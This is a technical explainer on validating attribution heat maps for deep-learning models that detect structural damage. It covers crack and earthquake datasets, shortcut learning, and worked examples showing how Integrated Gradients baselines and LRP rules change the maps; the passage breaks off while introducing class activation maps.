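# Have heat-map explanations of deep-learning models for structural damage been validated?

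## Damage recognition from images and what it means to validate an explanation

Image-based damage recognition uses computer models to find and grade damage to bridges, buildings and other structures in photographs. Most current models are deep neural networks, which learn the task from examples labelled by people. Such a network returns a label or a grade without a reason, so researchers often add an attribution map, or heat map, which scores each pixel or region of the image for its contribution to the model's output. When the map is overlaid in colour on the photograph, it seems to show why the network produced its output. Whether it does has to be tested, and the evidence needed depends on how the map will be used.

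### The tasks and the decisions behind them

The simplest task is to tell whether a patch, a small square cut from a photograph, shows cracked or intact concrete. Other tasks are to identify the component in view (such as a beam, column or wall) or to grade earthquake damage. The most detailed task is to outline the damage pixel by pixel.

On bridges, a model's output would feed a record that inspectors now make by hand. According to *dacl10k* (2023), which introduces a set of bridge damage images, the inspector photographs each defect and notes its class, size and location in a sketch. A national standard then recommends grades for structural integrity, traffic safety and durability. Later inspectors compare their findings with the old sketch to see whether the defect has grown. If a model misses a crack, the crack gets no grade, and the next team has no earlier record from which to measure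 its growth. Samsami and Nassar, who compare heat-map methods on bridge decks in *Faithful but Not Plausible?*, count cracking among the earliest visible signs of deterioration, so a miss can also delay repair past the period when it is easiest.

After an earthquake, inspectors decide whether people may go back into a building. Italian inspectors use a form called AeDES, which grades each structural element separately. *Vision-based Deep Learning Approaches for Post-Earthquake Building Damage Assessment* (Saquella, 2025) gives the form's thresholds for columns, where cracks of up to 0.5 mm count as slight damage and cracks wider than 3 mm as the heaviest level. The decision on the whole building often depends on its worst element, so misjudging one column can be enough to wrongly clear the building. New Zealand's inspectors post coloured placards: green for inspected, yellow for restricted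 access, and red for unsafe.

Human inspectors cleared the Canterbury Television building in Christchurch with a green sticker after the earthquake of September 2010, according to the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute's *Post-quake Inspections Mislead Building Occupants in Christchurch* (2018). It collapsed in the next large earthquake, in February 2011, and 115 people died. A receptionist told the Associated Press (2011) of "quite big cracks" and of daylight showing through from some offices. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported from the official inquiry that an engineer had recommended a further inspection of a major structural wall, but nobody carried it out. The case is only a limited argument for better damage recognition, because a model that recognised every visible crack would still not show how a building would perform in the next earthquake. A green sticker never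 meant a thorough structural analysis or a forecast of that kind either, according to an Associated Press investigation described by KTAR.

### How the networks work

A convolutional network applies many small filters to the image. Each filter is a grid of learned weights that slides across the picture. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. For a single-channel image *x*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the result at row *i* and column *j* is

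$$z_{ij} = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} w_{mn}\,x_{i+m,\,j+n} + b$$

Each filter produces a grid of values called a feature map. A filter that responds to thin dark lines gives high values along a crack, but also along a joint, a cable or the edge of a shadow. Later layers apply further filters to these feature maps. Pooling layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block, so the last feature maps are much coarser than the photograph. The final layers combine them into a class score, which is the network's number for one class, such as "cracked". A further step usually converts the scores into probabilities, and a threshold converts a probability into an answer.

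A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small tiles and represents each tile as a list of numbers. It then updates each tile's numbers using those of all the others, weighted in proportions that the network computes from the image. This operation, called self-attention, directly connects distant parts of the image. Heat-map methods designed for convolutional feature maps may therefore not work for vision transformers.

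Both kinds of network can do classification, which gives one answer for a whole image, or segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. A classifier's heat map estimates which pixels affected the class score. It is easily mistaken for a segmentation, which predicts where the crack is, because the two can look very similar. A classifier trained on patch labels is not trained on crack positions, and it may reach the right label without using the crack at all.

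### Four image sets

Much of the evidence on crack classifiers comes from the SDNET2018 dataset. For *SDNET2018*, Dorafshan, Thomas and Maguire (2018) photographed bridge-deck sections in a laboratory, and walls and pavements on the campus of Utah State University. They cut 230 photographs into 56,092 patches, each covering about 6 by 6 cm, and labelled 8,484 as cracked and 47,608 as intact. The cracks are 0.06 to 25 mm wide, and the pictures deliberately include shadows, stains, joints and holes. The labels don't mark where the cracks are, so researchers had to trace them by hand in the 2,025 cracked deck patches for *Automatic bridge crack detections*, a segmentation study.

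Unlike SDNET2018, DeepCrack includes crack masks, which are images in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to a crack. It is small, with 300 training and 237 test images according to *Leak-Free Cross-Validated Stacking with Per-Architecture Calibration for Sand-Boil Segmentation in Earthen Levees* (2026). Samsami and Nassar trained on SDNET2018 and compared heat maps with the cracks in DeepCrack. This is a sensible workaround, but it makes the result a little harder to interpret, because a poor match can come from the heat map or from the model's trouble with unfamiliar photographs.

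In *PEER Hub ImageNet*, Gao and Mosalam (2020) assembled 36,413 labelled images, including both whole structures and close-ups, for eight classification tasks. The tasks cover scene scale, presence of damage, spalling (loss of the concrete cover), material, degree of collapse, component, damage severity, and damage type, such as shear or bending. The images came largely from search engines and earthquake-engineering archives, and Saquella objects that assistants and volunteers labelled most of them under loosely defined severity grades. If an engineer and a model disagree about "moderate" damage, the disagreement may come from the labels.

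The fourth set, xBD, consists of satellite images from before and after 19 disasters. Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) report in *xBD* that it contains 850,736 building outlines, with damage graded on a four-level scale from "no damage" to "destroyed". They do not present the scale as an authoritative damage rating. Experts who checked random samples found 2–3% of the labels wrong and corrected them. Each building has a single grade even if only part of it is damaged, as *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes. Researchers can therefore use the labels to check whether a heat map falls on the building, but not whether it falls on the damaged part.

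### Why high accuracy is not enough

One problem with accuracy is that it can be high even when a model misses many cracks. About 85% of the bridge-deck patches in SDNET2018 are intact, so a program that labeled every patch "intact" would be right 85% of the time. Dorafshan and colleagues' convolutional network reached 90–92% accuracy on these patches. Samsami and Nassar's three models all exceeded 90% accuracy on deck patches but found only 56–65% of the cracked ones.

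A better-balanced score would fix that, but it would not show what the model relies on. In an invented example, a team photographs cracked walls on the shaded side of a building and intact walls on the sunny side, then trains a classifier. The large shadow is easier to detect than the thin, faint cracks, so the network learns to label shaded walls as cracked. It gets nearly all the test photographs right because they were held back from the same collection and have the same lighting, but it will fail on cracked walls in full sun.

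*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test sets often contain the same misleading cues as the training data, so standard accuracy stays high even when a model relies on them. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts the classic case, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures in a well-known benchmark of everyday photographs carried a watermark. A classifier relied on the watermark and failed once researchers removed it.

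Cutting photographs into patches adds another risk. SDNET2018 averages about 240 patches per photograph, so a random split puts pieces of the same wall, under the same light, into both training and test sets. *TinyML pipeline for efficient crack classification in UAV-based structural health inspections* splits the set by original photograph instead. That is better practice, but it would not fix the shadow classifier, because every photograph of a cracked wall in that classifier's collection has the shadow.

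Damage assessment has a real example of a shortcut like the shadow. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, suspected that models trained on xBD classify a building by its neighbours, since damage is clustered. They cut buildings out and pasted them, pixels unchanged, into other neighbourhoods. Outside flood events, the seven models tested this way classified 73–87% of intact buildings placed among heavily damaged ones as damaged. They classified only 11–23% of damaged buildings placed among intact ones as damaged. The predictions of a control model that saw only the building and a thin rim around it hardly changed, which suggests that the pasting itself did not cause the errors. On ordinary test images, the same seven models were 95–96% accurate on buildings that resemble their neighbours.

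Guo and colleagues left out floods because the xBD scale defines flood damage partly by the water around a building. For floods, then, the surroundings are legitimate evidence. A heat map alone can't show whether a highlighted region is a shortcut, because that depends on what the label means.

### Five ways for a map to be right

Suppose the shadow classifier receives a photograph of a wall with shadow covering its left half and a crack running down its sunlit right half. It correctly classifies the wall as cracked. One heat-map method highlights the shadow and another highlights the crack. There are at least five standards for judging which heat map is the better explanation, and they don't all lead to the same choice.

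**Faithfulness** is how well a map shows what the model used. By this standard the shadow map is right and the crack map is wrong, however convincing it looks. Editing the photograph can test this, because brightening the left half should make the score for "cracked" collapse, while painting over the crack should barely change it. Deletion and insertion tests automate the idea by removing or restoring pixels in order of their attribution and recording how the score changes. For a method to be validated, the score should respond more to the pixels the method ranks highly than to random pixels or those picked by a simple edge detector, over many images and several models. It is better still to test the method on models in which the experimenters planted the cue, because then they know what the map should show.

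**Localisation** is the degree to which a map coincides with damage that people have marked. The crack map does better on this criterion, which reverses the previous ranking. The evidence is a set of crack masks and a measure of overlap, such as the share of the map's total score that falls inside the mask. A comparison with a trivial method is again essential, because cracks are thin dark lines and an edge detector with no access to the classifier might trace them rather well. Overlap can also be accidental. If the shadow had fallen across the crack, the shadow map would have partly overlapped the mask too.

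An engineer would probably accept the map that highlights the crack and reject the other. This is a judgement of **plausibility**, the degree to which an engineer thinks a map highlights the right evidence. Plausible maps usually localise damage well too, but not always. An engineer may accept a broad highlight around a crack even though it overlaps poorly with a mask one or two pixels wide, or may find scattered dots unreadable even if most of them lie on the crack. Validating plausibility requires ratings from several qualified engineers who do not know which method produced which map, and a report of how far they agree. A researcher's own remark that the maps look reasonable is not enough.

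The **reliability of an explanation** concerns how it behaves beyond a single picture. A map should stay the same after a change in brightness too small to affect the model, but if someone retrains the classifier on evenly lit walls, the map should stop highlighting the shadow. Explanations should also be reliable for errors and unfamiliar images, where an inspector most needs help. Studies often don't test this. Samsami and Nassar, for example, computed their maps for cracked patches that the models had classified correctly, so their measurements do not cover missed cracks. Validation would need repeated maps under controlled changes, along with separate results for wrong answers and for photographs from other sites and cameras.

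**Usefulness** is whether seeing the explanation improves an engineer's decisions. The odd-looking shadow map may well do best, because it could warn an engineer not to trust the classifier, or prompt its developers to collect new photographs. The neat crack map could do harm by leading engineers to trust a model that will fail in sunlight. These are guesses about how people would react, and only an experiment can test them. Engineers would assess the same kinds of structures with the model's answer alone and with the answer plus a map, in random order, on cases where the true condition is known and the model is sometimes wrong. The experiment would compare missed damage, false alarms and time taken. Asking the engineers whether they liked the map, or whether it raised their trust, would not answer the question, since more trust in the shadow classifier would be a bad result.

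## Gradient attribution and layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient attribution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both start from the class score and work backwards through the network to the pixels. Their usual versions give every pixel its own score, which matters because cracks may be only a few pixels wide. For that reason, Forest, Porta and colleagues (2023) chose methods from these two families to trace cracks in masonry in *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI*. But the formulas can give completely different results for the same crack, as a model with three pixels can show.

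Suppose a photograph consists of three pixels in a row, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The outer two show intact wall and have brightness 0.9. The middle one is a dark crack with brightness 0.1, so the input is *x* = (0.9, 0.1, 0.9). A classifier with a single neuron computes the class score for "cracked" as

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 - 2x_2 - 0.6)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Most convolutional networks apply it after each layer. Here the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.6, so *S* = 1.0.

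This classifier responds to a dark pixel between brighter ones. Filling the crack so that all three pixels have brightness 0.9 reduces the score to zero. Every patch of uniform brightness scores zero, because the weights 1, −2 and 1 cancel and leave only the constant −0.6, called the bias. The bright pixels also matter because they provide the contrast, but an engineer who asks why the model reported a crack would expect the middle pixel to stand out.

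### The gradient and Input×Gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example, the gradient is (1, −2, 1). Brightening the crack pixel by 0.01 would lower the score by 0.02, while brightening either neighbour by the same amount would raise it by 0.01. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all pixels. Many published maps show only its absolute value, which here would make the crack the strongest pixel. If a map keeps the sign, a reader who takes negative values as evidence against a class would conclude that the crack counts against "cracked". Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, warn that practitioners can read the same heat map differently, especially if they don't know which method produced it.

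A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. With a fainter crack of brightness 0.3, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.6, but the gradient stays at (1, −2, 1). Saturation is a worse problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* alone is responsible for the whole output. A crack classifier could behave the same way on a wide, obvious crack if making it slightly darker no longer changes the score, and the gradient map could then be nearly blank on the clearest damage.

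Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea comes from linear models, where weight times value is what a feature adds to the total. In the example the result is (0.9, −0.2, 0.9), so the two intact pixels get high scores and the crack gets a small negative one. The crack pixel does add −0.2 to the sum inside the ReLU, but a pixel of intact wall in the same place would have added −1.8. The formula leaves out that comparison because it measures each pixel from zero, which here means black, and the crack's score is small because the crack is already nearly black.

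The result therefore depends on which brightness zero represents. Image software commonly subtracts a typical brightness from every pixel before passing the image to the network. If it subtracts 0.5, the inputs become (0.4, −0.4, 0.4). A network trained on such inputs could have the same weights and bias as before, and would then give every photograph the same score as the original classifier did. But Input×Gradient would now give (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), and the crack would rank first instead of last.

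### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The user chooses a baseline image *x′*, which stands for the absence of whatever the model is meant to detect. The method then fades the baseline gradually into the photograph, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between photograph and baseline:

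$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here *t* is the fraction of the fade completed. Because the path starts at the baseline, it crosses the region where the score changes, even if the score is flat at the photograph.

With a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU is 1.6*t* − 0.6. It is negative until *t* reaches 0.375, so the gradient is zero up to that point. For the remaining 62.5% of the path the gradient is (1, −2, 1), so its average over the whole path is (0.625, −1.25, 0.625). Multiplying by the pixel values gives (0.5625, −0.125, 0.5625).

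These three numbers add up to 1.0, the score of the photograph minus the score of the black image. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = S(x) - S(x')$$

Completeness holds because the score changes along the path only when pixels change. Each small change in the score is a sum of one term per pixel, and Integrated Gradients adds up each pixel's terms separately. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

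Completeness also provides a way to check the calculation, because software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They advise adding up the attributions and using more steps if the total is too far from that value. In the example, 20 steps give a total of 1.04. A single step, taken at the photograph itself, gives 1.6 and is the same as Input×Gradient.

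Attributions can add up to the correct total and still be divided among the pixels in different ways. Suppose the fade from black brings in the two bright pixels first and the crack afterwards. The score climbs to 1.2 and then falls to 1.0, so the attributions are (0.6, −0.2, 0.6). If the crack comes first, the score stays at zero until the bright pixels appear, and the attributions are (0.5, 0, 0.5). Both versions satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path on grounds of symmetry, proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

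### DeepLift and the SHAP approximations

DeepLift also needs a baseline, but it avoids the many steps. It runs the network once on the photograph and once on the baseline, and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two. It then divides the difference in the output by the difference in the input, and uses this ratio, the multiplier, where the gradient would have been. Under its basic "Rescale" rule, a ReLU whose input changes from *z′* to *z* has the multiplier

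$$m = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z')}{z - z'}$$

Multipliers combine across layers as gradients do, and a pixel's attribution is its combined multiplier times (*x* − *x′*). From a black baseline, the example's sum goes from −0.6 to 1.0 while the score goes from 0 to 1.0, so the multiplier is 1.0/1.6 = 0.625 and the attributions are again (0.5625, −0.125, 0.5625). DeepLift and Integrated Gradients agree for a single neuron but can differ in deeper networks. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs for which DeepLift gives different attributions.

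SHAP takes its definition from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the *d* pixels, and a pixel that has not yet "joined" keeps its baseline value. If *v*(*T*) is the class score when only the pixels in the set *T* have joined, the attribution of pixel *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

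The formula adds the pixels one at a time and averages the change in the score from adding pixel *i* over every possible order. With a black baseline, adding the crack pixel first changes nothing. Adding it second lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.1, and adding it last lowers the score from 1.2 to 1.0. Each position occurs in two of the six orders, so the crack pixel's average change is −0.133. The bright pixels get 0.567 each.

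With *d* pixels there are 2*ᵈ* sets to evaluate. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels has more than 65,000 pixels, so evaluating every set is infeasible, and even approximations based on sampling are slow. In *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) report that SHAP took 1,717 seconds on a table of bank loans with only 21 columns, while Integrated Gradients took 0.11 seconds.

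Studies of images therefore tend to use two faster approximations. DeepLiftShap runs DeepLift against several baseline images and averages the results. GradientShap does something similar with gradients, drawing a random baseline and a random point on the path each time:

$$\mathrm{GS}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Forest and colleagues note that GradientShap approximates SHAP values only if the model is linear and the features are independent. A deep network isn't linear, and neighbouring pixels in an image of a wall are far from independent. GradientShap is therefore probably better understood as Integrated Gradients averaged over several baselines than as a method for computing true Shapley values.

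### How a black baseline hides dark damage

None of the calculations so far with a black baseline gave the crack a positive attribution. If the baseline is instead an undamaged wall, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), the outer pixels match it and get exactly zero. The middle pixel differs by −0.8 and its average gradient is −1.25, so Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1, 0). DeepLift and the Shapley formula give the same answer.

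Both maps satisfy completeness for the same model and photograph, but they explain different comparisons. The bright pixels are why this patch scores higher than a black square, which is of little interest to an inspector. An inspector is more interested in why the patch scores higher than an intact wall, which is because of the crack.

Black became the usual baseline because of object recognition. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero and which contains no signal, and they consider a black image a natural way to represent the absence of objects. On a wall, though, darkness is often the signal. The zero-score test does not help here, because every uniform patch passes it:

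| Brightness of the uniform baseline | Left pixel | Crack | Right pixel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (black) | 0.5625 | −0.125 | 0.5625 |
| 0.1 (as dark as the crack) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (intact wall) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (white) | −0.0625 | 1.125 | −0.0625 |

The problem is clearest in the second row, where a pixel that equals the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the model depends on it, because the factor (*x* − *x′*) is zero. A perfectly black crack would therefore be invisible in any Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline.

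A similar problem may have affected an example in the original paper. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The insides of the lesions got negative attributions and their edges positive ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. They may be right, but the black-baseline map of the three-pixel crack also has a negative centre and positive surroundings, and that model gives the centre its largest weight. If the lesions were dark, a second map with a healthy retina as the baseline would have helped to show whether the network relies more on the edge of a lesion or on its interior.

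Forest and colleagues trained a convolutional network on patches from stone masonry walls cracked in laboratory load tests, and tested it on 309 patches, 100 of them cracked. When they used the standard baselines, a black image or random noise, attributions spread over large areas around the crack. They therefore averaged a sample of undamaged patches and used the mean image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. For the two SHAP approximations, they used ten undamaged patches as separate baselines.

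To measure the effect, they turned each Integrated Gradients map into a black-and-white mask with a simple threshold and compared it with the cracks that people had marked. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the crack with the share of the crack that the map highlights:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of crack pixels highlighted, *FP* the number of intact pixels highlighted, and *FN* the number of crack pixels missed. The score was 11.13% with the standard baseline and 18.91% with the mean undamaged image as the baseline. Applying the same thresholding to the greyscale photograph, without a classifier, gave 12.18%, so Integrated Gradients with the standard baseline located these cracks slightly worse than brightness alone did.

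The improvement fits the three-pixel calculation well, but it comes from one comparison, for one method on one set of walls, and 18.91% is still poor agreement. The F1 score measures how well a map locates the crack. A higher score does not make the second map more faithful to the model, because each map correctly divides up the score difference defined by its own baseline. With the new baseline, that difference is more likely to be attributed to pixels on the crack.

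The attribution moves onto the crack more because of the baseline than because of the integration. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also test a shortcut that keeps the baseline but takes the gradient only at the photograph. With an intact wall as the baseline, the shortcut gives (0, 1.6, 0) in the three-pixel example, so the attribution is on the right pixel and only its size is wrong.

No baseline suits every kind of damage. A white baseline would work for dark cracks but could hide efflorescence, the pale salt deposits that water leaves on masonry. An average of intact photographs is nearly uniform, so mortar joints and stains also differ from it and will show up if the model responds to them. Averaging the attributions from several intact patches, each used as a separate baseline, makes the result less dependent on any one patch. With two intact patches of brightness 0.9 and 0.7, the averaged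 attributions are (0.0625, 0.875, 0.0625). The outer pixels receive a small share because they are brighter than the 0.7 patch.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that studies should report them alongside the map. The baseline is particularly easy to misreport because software often uses an array of zeros by default. That array is a black image if the pixel values are raw, but usually a grey one if the software has first subtracted the average brightness.

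### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP does not compare the photograph with a baseline image. It treats the class score as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron divides what it receives among the neurons that fed into it. The guiding principle is conservation: the total relevance should be the same at every layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the class score,

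$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = S$$

where *i* runs over the neurons of one layer and *j* over those of the next.

The rules for dividing the relevance differ. Let *aᵢ* be the value of neuron *i*, *wᵢⱼ* its weight in neuron *j*, and *bⱼ* the bias of neuron *j*, so that the sum inside neuron *j* is *zⱼ* = Σᵢ*aᵢwᵢⱼ* + *bⱼ*. The basic rule, **LRP-0**, divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to that sum:

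$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

In the three-pixel example, *z* and *R* are both 1.0, so the pixels get (0.9, −0.2, 0.9) and the bias absorbs the remaining −0.6. Input×Gradient gives the pixels the same values. Oliva and Lago-Fernández explain that LRP-0 is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with each activation function's derivative replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, the derivative and this ratio both equal 1. On a plain ReLU network, LRP-0 therefore has the same blind spot for dark pixels, even though the user doesn't choose a black baseline.

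Even how the bias is treated changes the result. Some versions leave it out of the denominator, so the pixels receive all the relevance and conservation holds exactly. In the example, the denominator is then 1.6 and the attributions become (0.5625, −0.125, 0.5625), the same as Integrated Gradients gives from a black baseline.

LRP-0 becomes unstable when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 5 and −4.99 to get 0.01, and receives one unit of relevance. LRP-0 would pass on 500 units to one input and −499 to the other. The **epsilon rule** prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

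$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With *ε* = 0.25, the neuron passes on about 19.2 and −19.2, which nearly cancel, so most of its one unit of relevance is lost. The rule improves stability but loses some conservation, and it suppresses weak or contradictory signals the most.

The **gamma rule** favours positive weights. With *w*⁺ for the positive part of a weight (zero if the weight is negative), it is

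$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+) + b_j + \gamma b_j^+}\,R_j$$

A larger *γ* gives negative contributions less influence. The **alpha-beta rule** separates positive and negative contributions altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

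Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions, including the bias. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, only positive contributions count, and the three-pixel example gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the crack receives no relevance.

All of these rules suit the inner layers of a network, where values that have passed through a ReLU are never negative and zero means that a feature is absent. Pixels are different, because black is as real a value as white. The **z-B rule**, used for the first layer, takes this into account through the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, *l* and *h*:

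$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^+ - h\,w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k \big(x_k w_{kj} - l\,w_{kj}^+ - h\,w_{kj}^-\big)}\,R_j$$

If the weight is positive, the rule measures how far the pixel is above the lowest possible value. If the weight is negative, it measures how far the pixel is below the highest. With bounds of 0 and 1, the crack's term is −2 × (0.1 − 1) = 1.8, and each bright pixel's term is 0.9. Dividing each term by their sum gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The crack's darkness now counts as evidence of damage, without the need for a picture of an intact wall.

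| Rule | Left pixel | Crack | Right pixel | Bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LRP-0 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Epsilon, *ε* = 0.25 | 0.72 | −0.16 | 0.72 | −0.48 |
| Gamma, *γ* = 0.25 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.41 |
| Alpha-beta, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| z-B, bounds 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | none |

The example makes the z-B rule look slightly better than it is, because the example's network has only one layer. In a deep network, the z-B rule divides relevance among the pixels under each first-layer filter only after the rules in the later layers have determined how much relevance each filter receives.

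### Why different layers get different rules

In practice researchers mix the rules. Seibold, Künzel and colleagues (2022), in *From Explanations to Segmentation*, compared two mixtures on photographs of cracked sewer pipes and magnetic tiles. Their classifier was VGG-11, a convolutional network with eight convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives input from the whole preceding layer. One mixture came from earlier work on similar networks, and they found the other by experiment:

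| Part of the network | Earlier mixture | Seibold and colleagues' mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1st convolutional layer | z-B | z-B |
| 2nd and 3rd | gamma | alpha-beta, *α* = 2 |
| 4th | gamma | gamma |
| 5th to 8th | epsilon | gamma |
| Fully connected layers | LRP-0 | epsilon |

Seibold and colleagues choose the LRP rule by layer, working backward from the output. In the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-0 would stay close to what the network computed, but they use the epsilon rule because it is more selective and keeps the relevance on the most salient features. The gamma rule then spreads relevance over the whole feature, which for a crack should produce a connected line rather than isolated dots. In the lower layers, the alpha-beta rule treats supporting and inhibiting signals separately and gives more weight to the supporting ones. Finally, the z-B rule distributes the relevance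 to the pixels.

These reasons are sensible, but they concern what makes a good picture at least as much as what the network did. Seibold and colleagues wanted maps they could turn into crack outlines, so they had good reason to prefer rules that produce solid, connected shapes. Forest and colleagues adopted the same mixture for their masonry cracks, where LRP was among the better methods for tracing outlines. These results support using the mixture to locate cracks, but they don't show that it is more faithful than LRP-0. A different mixture would have given a different explanation of the same prediction.

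### Skip connections and transformers

The rules above pass relevance between consecutive layers. Many current networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. ResNet, a family of convolutional networks, is the best-known example. LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between the skip connection and the layers it bypasses.

Forest and colleagues write that LRP cannot be used with skip connections, although their appendix includes LRP results for a small ResNet. The software will produce a map, then, but it may not be a good one. According to Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, the original method can handle a skip connection that copies its input unchanged, but not one that also rescales it. Their solution divides the relevance according to the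 size of what each branch delivers. If the skip connection delivers *hₛ* and the main branch *hₘ*, the skip connection gets

$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R$$

and the main branch gets the rest, so the total is conserved. The absolute values have an odd consequence, however. If the skip connection delivers 1.2 and the main branch −0.2, the main branch has lowered the output, yet it receives a positive share of about 14%. LRP-0 would have given it −20%.

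Otsuki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet, using a 50-layer ResNet. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better. Ordinary LRP scored 1.1, Grad-CAM 37.1 and the new method 54.5. Some of that lead may come from a separate step that rounds the finished map to eight levels. In a simpler variant of the method, this rounding alone raised the score from 37.6, about level with Grad-CAM, to 51.0.

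The test also deleted pixels by setting them to zero, which would be a poor choice for cracks if zero means black. In the three-pixel example, deleting the crack this way raises the score from 1.0 to 1.2. The result therefore shows that LRP can work much better on ResNets than it used to, but not that it works on images of damage.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) treats the same junction differently, calculating the two branches' contributions separately and normalising them before adding them. This is because artefacts appear in the map if one branch's contributions are much larger than the other's. There are at least two ways to split the relevance, so a study that applies LRP to a ResNet has to specify which one it used.

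LRP is even harder to apply to vision transformers, because their blocks contain self-attention as well as skip connections. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which the LRP rules use to divide the relevance. Self-attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the proportions and the tile values, so a rule must also divide relevance between them. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension that sends relevance back through the attention and the other layers while conserving the total. Otsuki and colleagues object that earlier work on transformers ignored the skip connections. They suggest that their own splitting rule could handle these connections, but they did not test it on transformers.

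LRP maps can also lose detail when used for cracks. Forest and colleagues tested an LRP extension on a vision transformer that cuts a 224-pixel-wide image into tiles 16 pixels wide. The extension gives one score per tile, so the map had only 14 by 14 cells, each much wider than a typical crack. It matched the marked cracks about half as well as Integrated Gradients did on the same network. They attribute this to the coarse map and recommend tiles no more than 8 pixels wide, which would need more computing time and memory.

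## Class activation maps and their resolution

Gradient attribution and LRP usually trace a prediction back to the pixels. Class activation maps stop at a late layer, where a photograph 224 pixels wide may have shrunk to a 7 by 7 grid of cells, and then enlarge that grid to the size of the photograph. The resulting soft patch of colour is easy to read but can't show anything finer than a cell.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

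The original method, class activation mapping or CAM, works only on networks that end in a particular way. Global average pooling reduces each of the last feature maps to its mean, and the class score is a weighted sum of these means. Let *Aᵏᵢⱼ* be the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, *Z* the number of cells in a map, and *wₖ* the learned weight of map *k* for the class "cracked". Leaving out any bias, the score is

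$$S = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Both sides are the same sum in a different order. The bracket on the right gives one number per cell, and these numbers are the heat map:

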